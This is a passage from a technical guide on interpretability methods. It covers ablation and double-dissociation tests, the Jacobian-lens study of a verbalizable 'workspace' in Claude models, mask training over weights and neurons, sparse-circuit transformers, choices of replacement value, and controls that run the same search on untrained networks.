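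Jamaa and colleagues zeroed the 1 per cent of units with the strongest response. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units with the weakest response and the same number chosen at random, repeating the random draw 15 times for each model. The strongest responders were not significantly more important than both comparison groups on any benchmark. On a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the weakest responders did the most damage, although it should have changed little if those units were nearly inactive.

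Ablating units from the arithmetic localizer also reduced theory-of-mind performance more than ablating units from the theory-of-mind localizer did, on all three benchmarks. Testing the arithmetic units only on arithmetic could not have revealed this. The results do not directly contradict those for language, since Jamaa and colleagues did not test language units. The two studies also scored models differently. Jamaa and colleagues had a model write out its choice of answer, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the candidate answers. A model that had lost the ability to follow the answer format would fail the first kind of test but might pass the second.

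Neuropsychologists guard against such confusions by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one component impairs task X but not task Y, and damage to another impairs Y but not X. The first result alone is ambiguous, because X might be more fragile, so that almost any damage would impair it first. Fragility cannot explain both results, because if X were more fragile, damage that impairs Y should impair X too.

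Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, ran an experiment that could reveal such a pattern. They ablated the neurons that responded most selectively to each language and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each. When they changed the method for ranking the neurons, the language that had been harmed more by ablating the other's neurons became the one harmed less. The models do contain neurons that matter more for some languages than for others, but a claim about which language depends on which needs support from more than one selection method.

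### Selecting by one property and testing for others

According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly automatically, and some information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning by entering a shared workspace that all these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. They took no position on whether the models have experiences.

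They drew five properties from the theory:

- The model can put the representations into words.
- It can bring them up when instructed to.
- They carry the intermediate steps of its reasoning.
- Many different tasks can use the same representation.
- Routine processing does not need them.

They selected representations by the first property alone and then tested them for the other four.

The selection used a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a system's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. Let h(t) be the residual stream at some layer and token t, and let h_final(t′) be the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The lens for that layer is

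J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t),

taken over many pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J by the model's output weights gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the change at that layer that, on average, makes the model most inclined to say "spider", now or later. Averaging is essential. In a single prompt, a change might lead to "spider" only because of what that prompt happens to ask.

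To read an activation, the researchers rank these directions by how strongly each is present, which produces a list of words. The J-space is their name for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

#### The selecting property

Gurnee and colleagues first checked that the lens found what it was built to find. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was near the top of the lens's list just before the model answered. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with an equal amount of the "rugby" direction, the model answered "rugby".

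They then asked whether other representations of the same concept would have worked as well. They built a representation of each concept without the lens, by recording the model's activations when it was asked to talk about the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. Only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in these representations lay inside the J-space. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

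The gap is large, but some gap was to be expected. The researchers chose the directions because they tend to make the model say certain words, so changing them was likely to change what the model said.

#### The other four

The selection did not require the model to control these representations, but when the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-space. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". The copied sentence showed no sign of the fruit or the arithmetic. Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared in the J-space. Telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear less often than telling it to think about the concept, but more often than giving no instruction.

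To test reasoning, the researchers used prompts that left a middle step unstated, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the J-space, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps like this produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

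A predicted wrong answer is better evidence than a fall in accuracy. Almost any damage can stop a model from outputting 8, but damage alone is unlikely to make it output 6 when the researcher inserts an ant, and the predicted number when the researcher inserts another animal. The objections to zero ablation are therefore much weaker here.

Another objection is that the "spider" direction might contain a little of the answer "8", so the swap changes the answer directly. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth in the network. Swapping the animals worked about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the answer.

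The researchers again compared the J-space with everything outside it, using representations of the middle step built without the lens. Over 90 prompts, swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the rest. When they swapped the rest while holding the relevant J-space directions at their original values, the figure fell from 28 to 6 per cent, so most of the effect of swapping the rest had passed through the J-space.

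To test whether many tasks could use one representation, researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit would have changed at most one answer.

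The swap was less reliable across the wider set of countries, months, animals and number words. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Failures were concentrated where the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space, as it was for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or may represent them inside it in a form that the directions for number words do not match, but the failed swaps are consistent with both explanations.

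The last property is that routine processing does not need the J-space. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish. Similarly, changing the count for the length of a line of text altered the number the model reported, from 46 to 65 in one case, but not where it started a new line.

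In a broader test, researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token across many layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. A double dissociation would also require a component whose removal stopped the model from continuing Spanish text but left it able to name the language. Without that second result, two-step questions might have suffered more just because two-step reasoning is more fragile. This explanation is less likely because ablation harmed performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

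#### Why the untested properties carry more weight

If a researcher scores 100,000 units that respond at random and keeps the best 1 per cent, those 1,000 units will have impressive scores simply because they were selected for them. Testing the units on new examples of the same task will show that the scores were due to luck. Wu and colleagues saw this effect with neurons that seemed to respond to a single concept. On the examples used for selection, the neurons' responses to their concept differed from their other responses by about 6 standard deviations. On new examples, the gap was about 2, and for some neurons it was no larger than the gap for a made-up concept.

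The test used to select components can consistently measure the wrong property, and new examples will not reveal this error. For example, a unit that responds to familiar words will separate sentences from non-words however many new sentences the researcher collects. A test for a different property can expose the error. If the J-space directions had merely pushed the model towards certain words, replacing "spider" with "ant" should have made it output "ant". Instead, it output "6", the number of legs an ant has, which that explanation does not predict.

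The second test adds less evidence the more its result already follows from the first. Gurnee and colleagues found that the network's MLP layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and took this as a sign that the directions broadcast information widely. In their section of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness point out that we should expect a lens that looks for directions with large effects on output to find influential ones. The amplification is therefore weaker support than the two-step questions, where the model had to use a word it never said.

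They also distinguish a set of representations that share these properties from a single workspace. Representations useful for arithmetic and for creative writing might both be available to report, but become available through separate mechanisms and hardly affect each other. They think the study shows that such a set exists, but not yet that it forms a single workspace.

#### Limits from neuroscience

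Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, call the study a landmark but list several differences from the brain.

In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, an event called ignition. Gurnee and colleagues had not tested for it in early drafts of their study. In an experiment they added later, they blended the input encodings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a step towards ignition, but say it has yet to be fully demonstrated.

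They also thought 25 active concepts was a lot, given that human working memory holds three or four items. Many of the 25 were related words for the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Two other differences are structural. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. The theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space consists of directions that share their units with everything else the model represents, so a researcher could not cut out the workspace by choosing neurons to remove.

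In the same commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports an attempt to repeat parts of the study on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to think about a concept worked moderately well. The evidence for multi-step reasoning was weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the effect in this model might have come from related words such as "France" and "Paris". Tests with rhymes and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to experimental error or a weaker model. He was still persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a shared space that the lens partly reveals.

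### What to fix in advance

Researchers can unintentionally make a test easier to pass by trying several versions and reporting the one that worked. Suppose they try five layers, five intervention strengths and two scores, which makes 50 versions. If a component without the capability had a 5 per cent chance of passing each one independently, it would have a 92 per cent chance of passing at least once. Real versions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5 per cent.

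The test needs to specify its selection rule because the rule can determine which neurons it finds. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to numbers. When they ranked neurons by how closely activation followed a straight line as the number increased, they found only neurons whose activation rose or fell with the number. A rule that allowed for curves also found neurons in every model that responded most to numbers in the middle of the range. Either rule alone would have supported a confident but incomplete account of how models represent numbers.

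The result of a test also depends on the strength and layer of the intervention. Wu and colleagues added directions for concepts such as Paris to five models of different sizes and checked whether each model became more likely to mention the concept. With a layer and strength chosen by hand, the share of concepts that passed varied erratically between models, from 25 to 88 per cent. When they instead tuned the layer and strength for each model on some of the concepts and tested on the rest, 71 to 100 per cent passed. The best layer was about four-fifths of the way through the network, and never at the two-thirds point they had first picked.

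Their pass mark also shows how to make a test demanding. For a target T and a control C, such as Paris and Tokyo, the score is the difference in their log-probabilities, log p(T) − log p(C). A concept passes only if its own direction raises this score, the control's direction lowers it, and random directions do neither. A direction that merely disturbs the model is unlikely to meet all three conditions.

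A test's pass mark needs to be stated because similar success rates can rest on different ones. In the workspace study, the success rate was 59 per cent for naming a concept and 61 per cent for two-step questions. A trial counted towards the first figure if the new concept was among the model's top five answers, but towards the second only if the new answer came first, which is harder to achieve.

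The comparison units should match the candidate units in everything except the capability. Random units must be equal in number and preferably come from the same layers, because damage to some layers harms performance more than damage to others. It is also useful to compare against units selected for a different capability. Jamaa and colleagues found that damaging the units chosen by an arithmetic localizer hurt theory of mind more than damaging those chosen by a theory-of-mind localizer, which a comparison with random units alone would not have revealed.

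Researchers can't know some settings beforehand, such as the layer where a new model represents a concept. They can instead fix the procedure for choosing the setting, and use separate examples for choosing it and for computing the final score. They can try as many versions as they like on the first set of examples, as long as they run the test on the second set only once.

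## Isolating the component

After fixing the test, the researcher has to decide which parts of the network to keep when running the test. Trying every combination is impossible. Even the toy adder network, with only 1,000 weights, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible components, because the researcher can keep or delete each weight. Researchers instead train a mask, which selects the parts to keep, in much the same way as they train a network. They start with nearly everything switched on and make many small adjustments that remove whatever is unnecessary for the task.

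Csordás and colleagues trained masks over the individual weights of ordinary networks. Gao and colleagues trained masks over neurons and channels, in networks they had built to have few connections. With either method, the result also depends on what the researcher substitutes for the missing parts and how finely they divide the network.

### Training a mask

Csordás and colleagues first train a network on its whole task, such as both adding and multiplying. They then search for a component in six steps.

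1. Freeze the weights, so that nothing the network has learned can change.
2. Choose a target task, such as the addition examples alone.
3. Give every weight its own probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
4. Use these probabilities to draw a random mask, run the masked network on some examples and measure its error.
5. Adjust the probabilities to reduce the error, with a penalty for keeping weights, and return to step 4.
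6. After many rounds, keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5 and delete the rest.

Step 5 is the difficult one. Gradient descent adjusts each probability according to how the error would change if that probability changed slightly. But a weight is either included or excluded, and a slight change in its probability usually doesn't change which, so the error can't be used to work out whether to raise or lower the probability.

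Two formulas get around this. Each weight i has a learnable number lᵢ, called a logit, which the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance of keeping the weight, and a logit of 2.2 gives about 90 per cent. The procedure draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂, and computes

sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ).

This formula is the Gumbel-sigmoid. The random numbers add noise to the logit, and τ, the temperature, controls how close the result tends to be to 0 or 1. The result sᵢ is a soft decision, somewhere between deleting the weight and keeping it. The second formula, the straight-through estimator, turns it into a hard decision bᵢ:

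bᵢ = [1(sᵢ > 0.5) − sᵢ]_stop + sᵢ.

The term 1(sᵢ > 0.5) equals 1 if sᵢ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When the network runs, the two copies of sᵢ cancel, so bᵢ is exactly 0 or 1, and the network uses the weight wᵢ × bᵢ. The label "stop" makes the training software treat everything in the brackets as a constant when it computes the adjustments. The constant then drops out, leaving only the smooth sᵢ, which responds to small changes in the logit.

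Suppose a weight has a logit of 2.2 and the temperature is 1. If the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.6, the noise term is about 0.86, so sᵢ is σ(1.34) = 0.79 and the network keeps the weight. If they are 0.02 and 0.8, the noise term is about 2.86, so sᵢ is 0.34 and the network runs without it.

The noise has this form so that the probability of keeping a weight is exactly σ(lᵢ). The soft decision exceeds 0.5 when lᵢ is greater than log(log U₁ / log U₂). This is equivalent to U₁ > U₂^k, where k = e^lᵢ, which for two uniform random numbers has probability 1 − 1/(k + 1) = σ(lᵢ). The temperature does not appear in this condition, so it does not affect how often the network keeps a weight, and Csordás and colleagues set it to 1 throughout.

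The penalty is α(l₁ + l₂ + … + l_N), where N is the number of weights and α sets the penalty's strength. It pushes every logit down equally, so a weight survives only if deleting it would increase the error enough to push its logit back up. If α is too small, the mask keeps weights the task does not need, and two functions may appear to share more weights than they do. If α is too large, the mask discards weights the task needs. To choose α, the researchers train a mask on the network's full task and increase α until performance starts to drop, then reduce it until the masked network recovers, for example, 95 per cent of its original performance.

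A mask with values between 0 and 1 would be easier to train, but it could create a skill instead of finding one. Suppose a neuron computes 3a + b. A mask that multiplied the first weight by one third would turn this into a + b, a sum the network never computed. A mask of zeros and ones can produce only 3a + b, 3a, b or 0, none of which is a + b. Binary masks reduce the risk but don't remove it, since researchers have found some that get even untrained networks to perform some tasks.

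Because the procedure is random, two runs could produce different masks. Csordás and colleagues checked this on ten networks that classify photographs, training two masks for each of 100 target tasks. On average, both masks kept 93 per cent of the weights that at least one of them kept.

### One network that adds and multiplies

In the first experiment, a real version of the toy adder, the network received two two-digit numbers and a switch, and returned the last two digits of their sum or product, depending on the switch. Csordás and colleagues used a feedforward network, which passes information through its layers once, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps. Both learned the task almost perfectly. The researchers then trained one mask on addition and another on multiplication.

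In the feedforward network, the addition mask scored 100 per cent on addition and 0 on multiplication, and the multiplication mask scored 100 per cent on multiplication and 1 per cent on addition. When the switch selected the other operation, the masked network mostly performed the one it still could. The masked LSTM tended to produce numbers that were neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were less separate than the feedforward network's.

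These are isolation tests, and both components passed. The removal tests, in which the researchers inverted each mask, deleting only the weights it had kept, went less well. Without the addition weights, the feedforward network scored 13 per cent on addition but only 69 per cent on multiplication. Without the multiplication weights, it scored 17 per cent on multiplication and 20 per cent on addition. The LSTM scored 6 per cent or below on both operations with either inverted mask.

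The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so deleting it removed much more of the network. The difference in size also limits one natural measure of sharing, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Even if every addition weight were also a multiplication weight, this measure would be only 1/3.8, or 26 per cent. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divided the overlap by the size of the smaller mask, which gives 100 per cent in that case. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers, where they had the same inputs and outputs, than in the layers between. The network had specialised to some extent, but removing all the weights it used for addition would also have damaged its multiplication.

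### One network that adds twice

In the second experiment, the network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and returned a + b and c + d. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs. An efficient network would have one adder and use it for both sums. The researchers gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, with the other inputs set to zero, so that it could reuse an adder in this way. The table shows accuracy as a percentage. Guessing would score about 1%.

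| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Everything except the mask for a + b | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Everything except the mask for c + d | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

The first row would look the same whether the network had one adder or two. The mask for a + b need not keep the weights that bring in c and d, so c + d would fail even if a shared adder were intact. The second row points to separate adders. If both sums depended on one adder, deleting it would have ruined both, but the feedforward network still got c + d right 94 per cent of the time, and the LSTM lost no accuracy.

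The networks had therefore learned addition twice. A method that could not detect sharing would have given the same result, so Csordás and colleagues edited a feedforward network so that its middle layers treated both pairs identically. When they trained masks on this network, they found almost complete sharing in those layers.

The two experiments suggest that whether functions share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on what they compute. Addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs and shared many weights, while two identical additions with separate inputs and outputs shared few. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a network would have to bring different inputs to the same place in the same format, and the weights that move information also tend to transform it. So after researchers find one part of a network that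 adds, there may still be others to find.

The separation was also less complete than it appears in the table. When the researchers inverted the mask for a + b only in the middle layers and left the first and last layers whole, the feedforward network scored around 90 per cent on both sums. The network seems to have contained other weights that could add a and b once they had access to all the inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues could not fully explain this, but spare copies of a function are one reason a removal test can fail.

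### How the examples shape the component

A mask keeps only the weights that its training examples require. If none of the addition examples involved carrying a digit, the mask would drop the weights needed for carrying, and the resulting component would fail on 17 + 25.

Csordás and colleagues used this property to study whether networks learn general rules. They trained a network to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as "JUMP JUMP". They then trained a mask on a smaller set of commands, in which "jump" appeared only on its own and other verbs appeared in combinations. If the network applied one rule for "twice" to every verb, the mask would keep that rule, because the smaller set also required it. But the masked network did much worse on combinations with "jump", and the mask had deleted almost half the output weights for "JUMP". The researchers concluded that the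 network had used separate weights for particular combinations.

The same idea can find the weights needed for only one class. For networks that sort photographs into ten classes, Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more that each left out one class. Leaving out a class reduced performance on it by 40 to 60 per cent in a simple network and by almost 100 per cent in a larger one, with little effect on the other classes. Without the airplane weights, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

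### Training networks with few connections

Mask training can show that a component exists without making it understandable. Gao and colleagues point out that circuits found by pruning ordinary language models are too large to interpret directly, so they instead trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero.

After each step, the training procedure set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number over roughly the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 1,000. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily take part in many computations at once, so training tends to give each task its own small set of parts.

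The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. For each task, they trained a mask much as Csordás and colleagues did, with three differences. The mask covers nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, instead of weights. Disabled nodes keep their average activation. The researchers also fixed the target loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent, and searched for the smallest circuit that reached it. Circuits chosen this way were much smaller than circuits made of the nodes with the largest estimated effect on the loss.

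Circuits about 16 times smaller than usual are easier to follow. One example is the circuit for closing a string. If the code so far is `print("hello`, the model must close the string with a double quotation mark, and the circuit does this in three stages.

1. In the first MLP layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark. One, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The other, the quote type, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
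2. In a later layer, an attention head decides where to look by comparing a "query" number at the last token with a "key" number at each earlier token. The query here is always positive and the key is the quote detector, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the quote type from the opening mark to the last token. The copied number is positive, so the model predicts a double mark. If the string had begun with a single mark, the number would have been negative and the model would have predicted a single one.

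The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Circuits for other tasks were less isolated. The one for counting how deeply lists are nested has 6 main channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers simplified it by hand. They also adjusted the scale of each pruned circuit's final output to correct over- or underconfidence, but say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

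The nesting circuit estimates depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A long nested list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model write one closing bracket where two are needed, as if the list were flat. The full model made the predicted mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The mask was not trained on such lists, so the error is strong evidence that the circuit reflects what the full network does.

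The removal test described earlier, in which disabling only the circuit ruined performance, supports the same conclusion. When Gao and colleagues removed larger circuits, the remaining model did slightly worse.

### What sparse training costs

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and the zeros scattered through a sparse model break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues do not expect models trained this way to match the most capable ones.

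Training an ordinary model and deleting weights afterwards would take much less compute, but it may not make the model's circuits smaller. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from models that classify images and then retrained them to recover accuracy. In the original model, the circuit for recognising one class, such as American alligators, contained 15 per cent of the nodes on average. The pruned models' circuits were 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points larger in the main comparison. They contained fewer weights only because the whole network did.

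The two studies differ in too many ways to show exactly why their results diverge. Zhang worked with images instead of code, removed fewer weights, and removed them after training. The timing is a plausible explanation, because a network that is sparse during most of its training has to learn solutions that need few connections, while one pruned afterwards learned its solution without that constraint.

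Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" between them at every layer. A bridge is a pair of simple functions that translate one model's activations into the other's and back. Training rewards accurate translation, as well as good predictions when the computation starts in one model and crosses to the other partway through.

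In one experiment, the researchers changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model from "double" to "single" and used the bridge to translate the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second experiment, they tried to make the ordinary model treat a line beginning with "return" like a line beginning with "while", which should end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

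Both experiments used the same small, four-layer ordinary model. They showed that a direction in the model affects its choice of quotation mark. This is a weaker test than isolation, because nobody ran the corresponding part of the model by itself.

### What to put in place of the missing parts

When other parts of the network are disabled, the component still needs values in place of their outputs. The three common replacements are zero, an average output, and the output from a different input, and each disturbs the component differently.

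Setting the neurons outside a component to zero is harmless only if zero is a normal value for them. Suppose a neuron outside the component always has an activation between 9 and 11, and a neuron inside it switches on when its total input exceeds 8. The outside neuron carries almost no information, but setting it to zero switches the inside neuron off permanently. The component would then fail the test because it had lost a steady background signal, whether or not it has the capability.

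Replacing the activation with its average, 10, solves that problem. The component still gets its usual background, but no information about the current input. But the average can itself be abnormal. If the quote type is +1 for half of all strings and −1 for the other half, its average is 0, a value it never has inside a string. A later part of the network might respond unpredictably to a string with no type.

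Gao and colleagues accept this risk. They argue that an abnormal value matters only if the circuit depends on the node that supplies it, and that it is then much more likely to harm performance than to improve it. If so, averages will make good circuits look worse far more often than they make bad ones look good.

Values taken from another input are ones the node actually produces. But they give the component misleading information instead of none, and they may combine features that never occur together, such as the key from one program and the quote type from another. How severe this is depends on which input supplies the values.

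Researchers often replace activations with those from a matched input that differs only in the feature of interest. This disturbs the model little, but it can miss parts of the circuit. In one task from Gao and colleagues, the model must determine whether a variable holds a set or a string, which requires carrying the variable's name from one place to another. Both inputs in a matched pair use the same name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name in place, and a circuit can pass the test without including the parts that carry it. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that circuits scored well more easily under this method but were less satisfactory as explanations.

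Replacing a part's values with those from randomly chosen inputs is a much stricter test than replacing them with averages. If the part is irrelevant, any value it normally takes should work as well as any other. In early results, Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass, and they say their circuits do not fully pass it.

All three methods can also change the parts that the researcher meant to leave alone. Most transformers contain normalisation steps, which divide activations by a measure of their overall magnitude. If disabling other nodes reduces that magnitude from 10 to 2, the step makes the surviving activations five times larger than they would otherwise be. A few nodes can then make up for many missing ones, so a circuit can look smaller than it is.

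Zhang limited this effect by dividing by the larger of the current size and the size in the full network for the same input. In the example, the step would still divide by 10. Without this limit, the original and moderately pruned models lost far more fidelity than the heavily pruned ones, which would have made pruning seem to simplify the circuits.

Zhang also repeated part of the comparison using activations from other images instead of averages. The circuits of one 70 per cent pruned model were still larger than the original model's, but those of a 90 per cent pruned model no longer clearly differed in size from the original's.

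The choice of replacement value affects the search as well as the final test. Csordás and colleagues delete weights by setting them to zero, and they train the mask under the same condition, so it selects weights that work when the others are zero. The mask may therefore keep a weight only because it supplies a background signal that an average would also have supplied. A component that also passes the test when averages or values from random inputs replace the deleted parts is less likely to depend on how the researcher isolated it.

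### Which units to cut

Weights are the finest units available. Csordás and colleagues chose them because several computations can share a neuron that only passes signals along. In an LSTM, for example, the current input and the network's memory both control the same gate neurons, but through different weights. A mask over weights could separate these two influences, which a mask over neurons would show as one shared component. But a list of thousands of weights is hard to interpret, even when the component it describes passes every test.

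Attention heads are much coarser. A model has few enough of them to test individually, but a head can contain more than a task needs. The string-closing circuit uses only one key channel and one value channel of its head, and a mask over whole heads would have kept the head's other channels too.

The most active dispute is about neurons. Many researchers stopped using them because the same neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept across many neurons and reuses those neurons for other concepts. If this is right, disabling neurons to remove one concept will also damage others.

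The usual remedy is to use learned features. A researcher trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection, and then treats each direction as a unit. But the autoencoder only approximates the original network, so a circuit made of its features may partly reflect the approximation. Gao and colleagues raise this objection against such methods in general.

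Recent evidence favours neurons more than the superposition account would suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. This weakens one argument for learned features, which was that they should give smaller circuits.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

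On this account, much of the apparent mixture comes from neurons starting to respond to neighbouring cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the neuron's final behaviour might think that its triggers had nothing in common.

The percentages come from preliminary checks, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. They also depend on what counts as one job and on whether to include weak activations, which tend to be more varied. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to sea voyages and steam engines.

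In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron writes a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In about 1 per cent or less of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

For isolating a component, a neuron's effect on the output is a more useful measure than what activates it, because disabling the neuron removes that effect. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron activates for two subjects but promotes the same output for both. Disabling it to study how the model answers questions about password cracking would also affect answers about the Bible,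 so even a neuron with one clear output may not belong to a single capability.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a researcher can still work out how the model recalls the fact, but removing any one of them would probably have little effect.

Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), notes that neurons have a practical advantage because they need no further training or labelled examples. A researcher can begin cutting at once, and the units are the ones the network uses.

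The number of neurons a component would need is less certain. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. When they disabled the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations each time the model ran, its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They found that most neurons have one dominant role, although some have several.

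inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that this result came from a single model and left out a group of neurons that is always active. With that group included, the same rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. The post then tested 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

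These counts are for predicting text in general, and a narrow task such as closing a string could need far fewer. But they are some evidence that a component can be large even when each of its neurons is easy to understand. For a broad capability in a large model, a mask over neurons might keep tens of thousands of units, each with a function that a person could describe. The researcher would still have to work out how those units produce the capability together.

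## Checking that a pass is real

A component can pass an isolation test even if the network never had the capability. A mask search tries a huge number of weight combinations and keeps one that scores well, so it may build a working adder from weights that did something else in the full network, or nothing useful.

### How a search can build what it finds

Suppose an untrained network has four neurons with random weights. Given the numbers a and b, the neurons output:

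- neuron 1: 0.9a − 0.4b
- neuron 2: 0.2a + 0.8b
- neuron 3: −0.7a + 0.3b
- neuron 4: −0.1a + 0.6b

The network adds these up, so its output is 0.3a + 1.3b, not a + b. But if a mask deletes neuron 3, the other three give exactly a + b. So one of the 16 possible masks produces an adder from a network that had not learned to add.

These weights were chosen to make the example work, and four random neurons would rarely work as well. But every extra neuron doubles the number of possible masks, so a large network gives far more chances of finding one that passes. Freezing the weights does not prevent this, because mask training can still fit the network to examples by changing which weights are used, much as ordinary training does by changing their values.

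Testing on new examples does not help either, because the mask in this example adds every pair of numbers correctly.

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) showed that this happens in practice. While investigating why heavily pruned networks trained so well in Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket experiments, Zhou and colleagues found masks that made untrained networks perform far better than chance. With such a mask, a network with random weights classified handwritten digits with 86 per cent accuracy and small photographs with 41 per cent. Guessing would score about 10 per cent, since both tasks have ten classes. They called these masks "supermasks" and concluded that masking behaves like training.

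Finding that an isolated part of a trained network recognises digits with 86 per cent accuracy shows little about what that part learned in training, because masks over random weights can also recognise digits. The score would be stronger evidence on a task that such masks cannot do.

### Running the same search on an untrained network

The obvious control is to run the same search on a network of the same design with new random weights and compare the scores. If the search finds a mask that scores 98 per cent in the trained network and another that scores 97 per cent in the untrained one, the search alone can account for the pass. If the untrained network reaches only 30 per cent, training must have contributed most of what the component can do.

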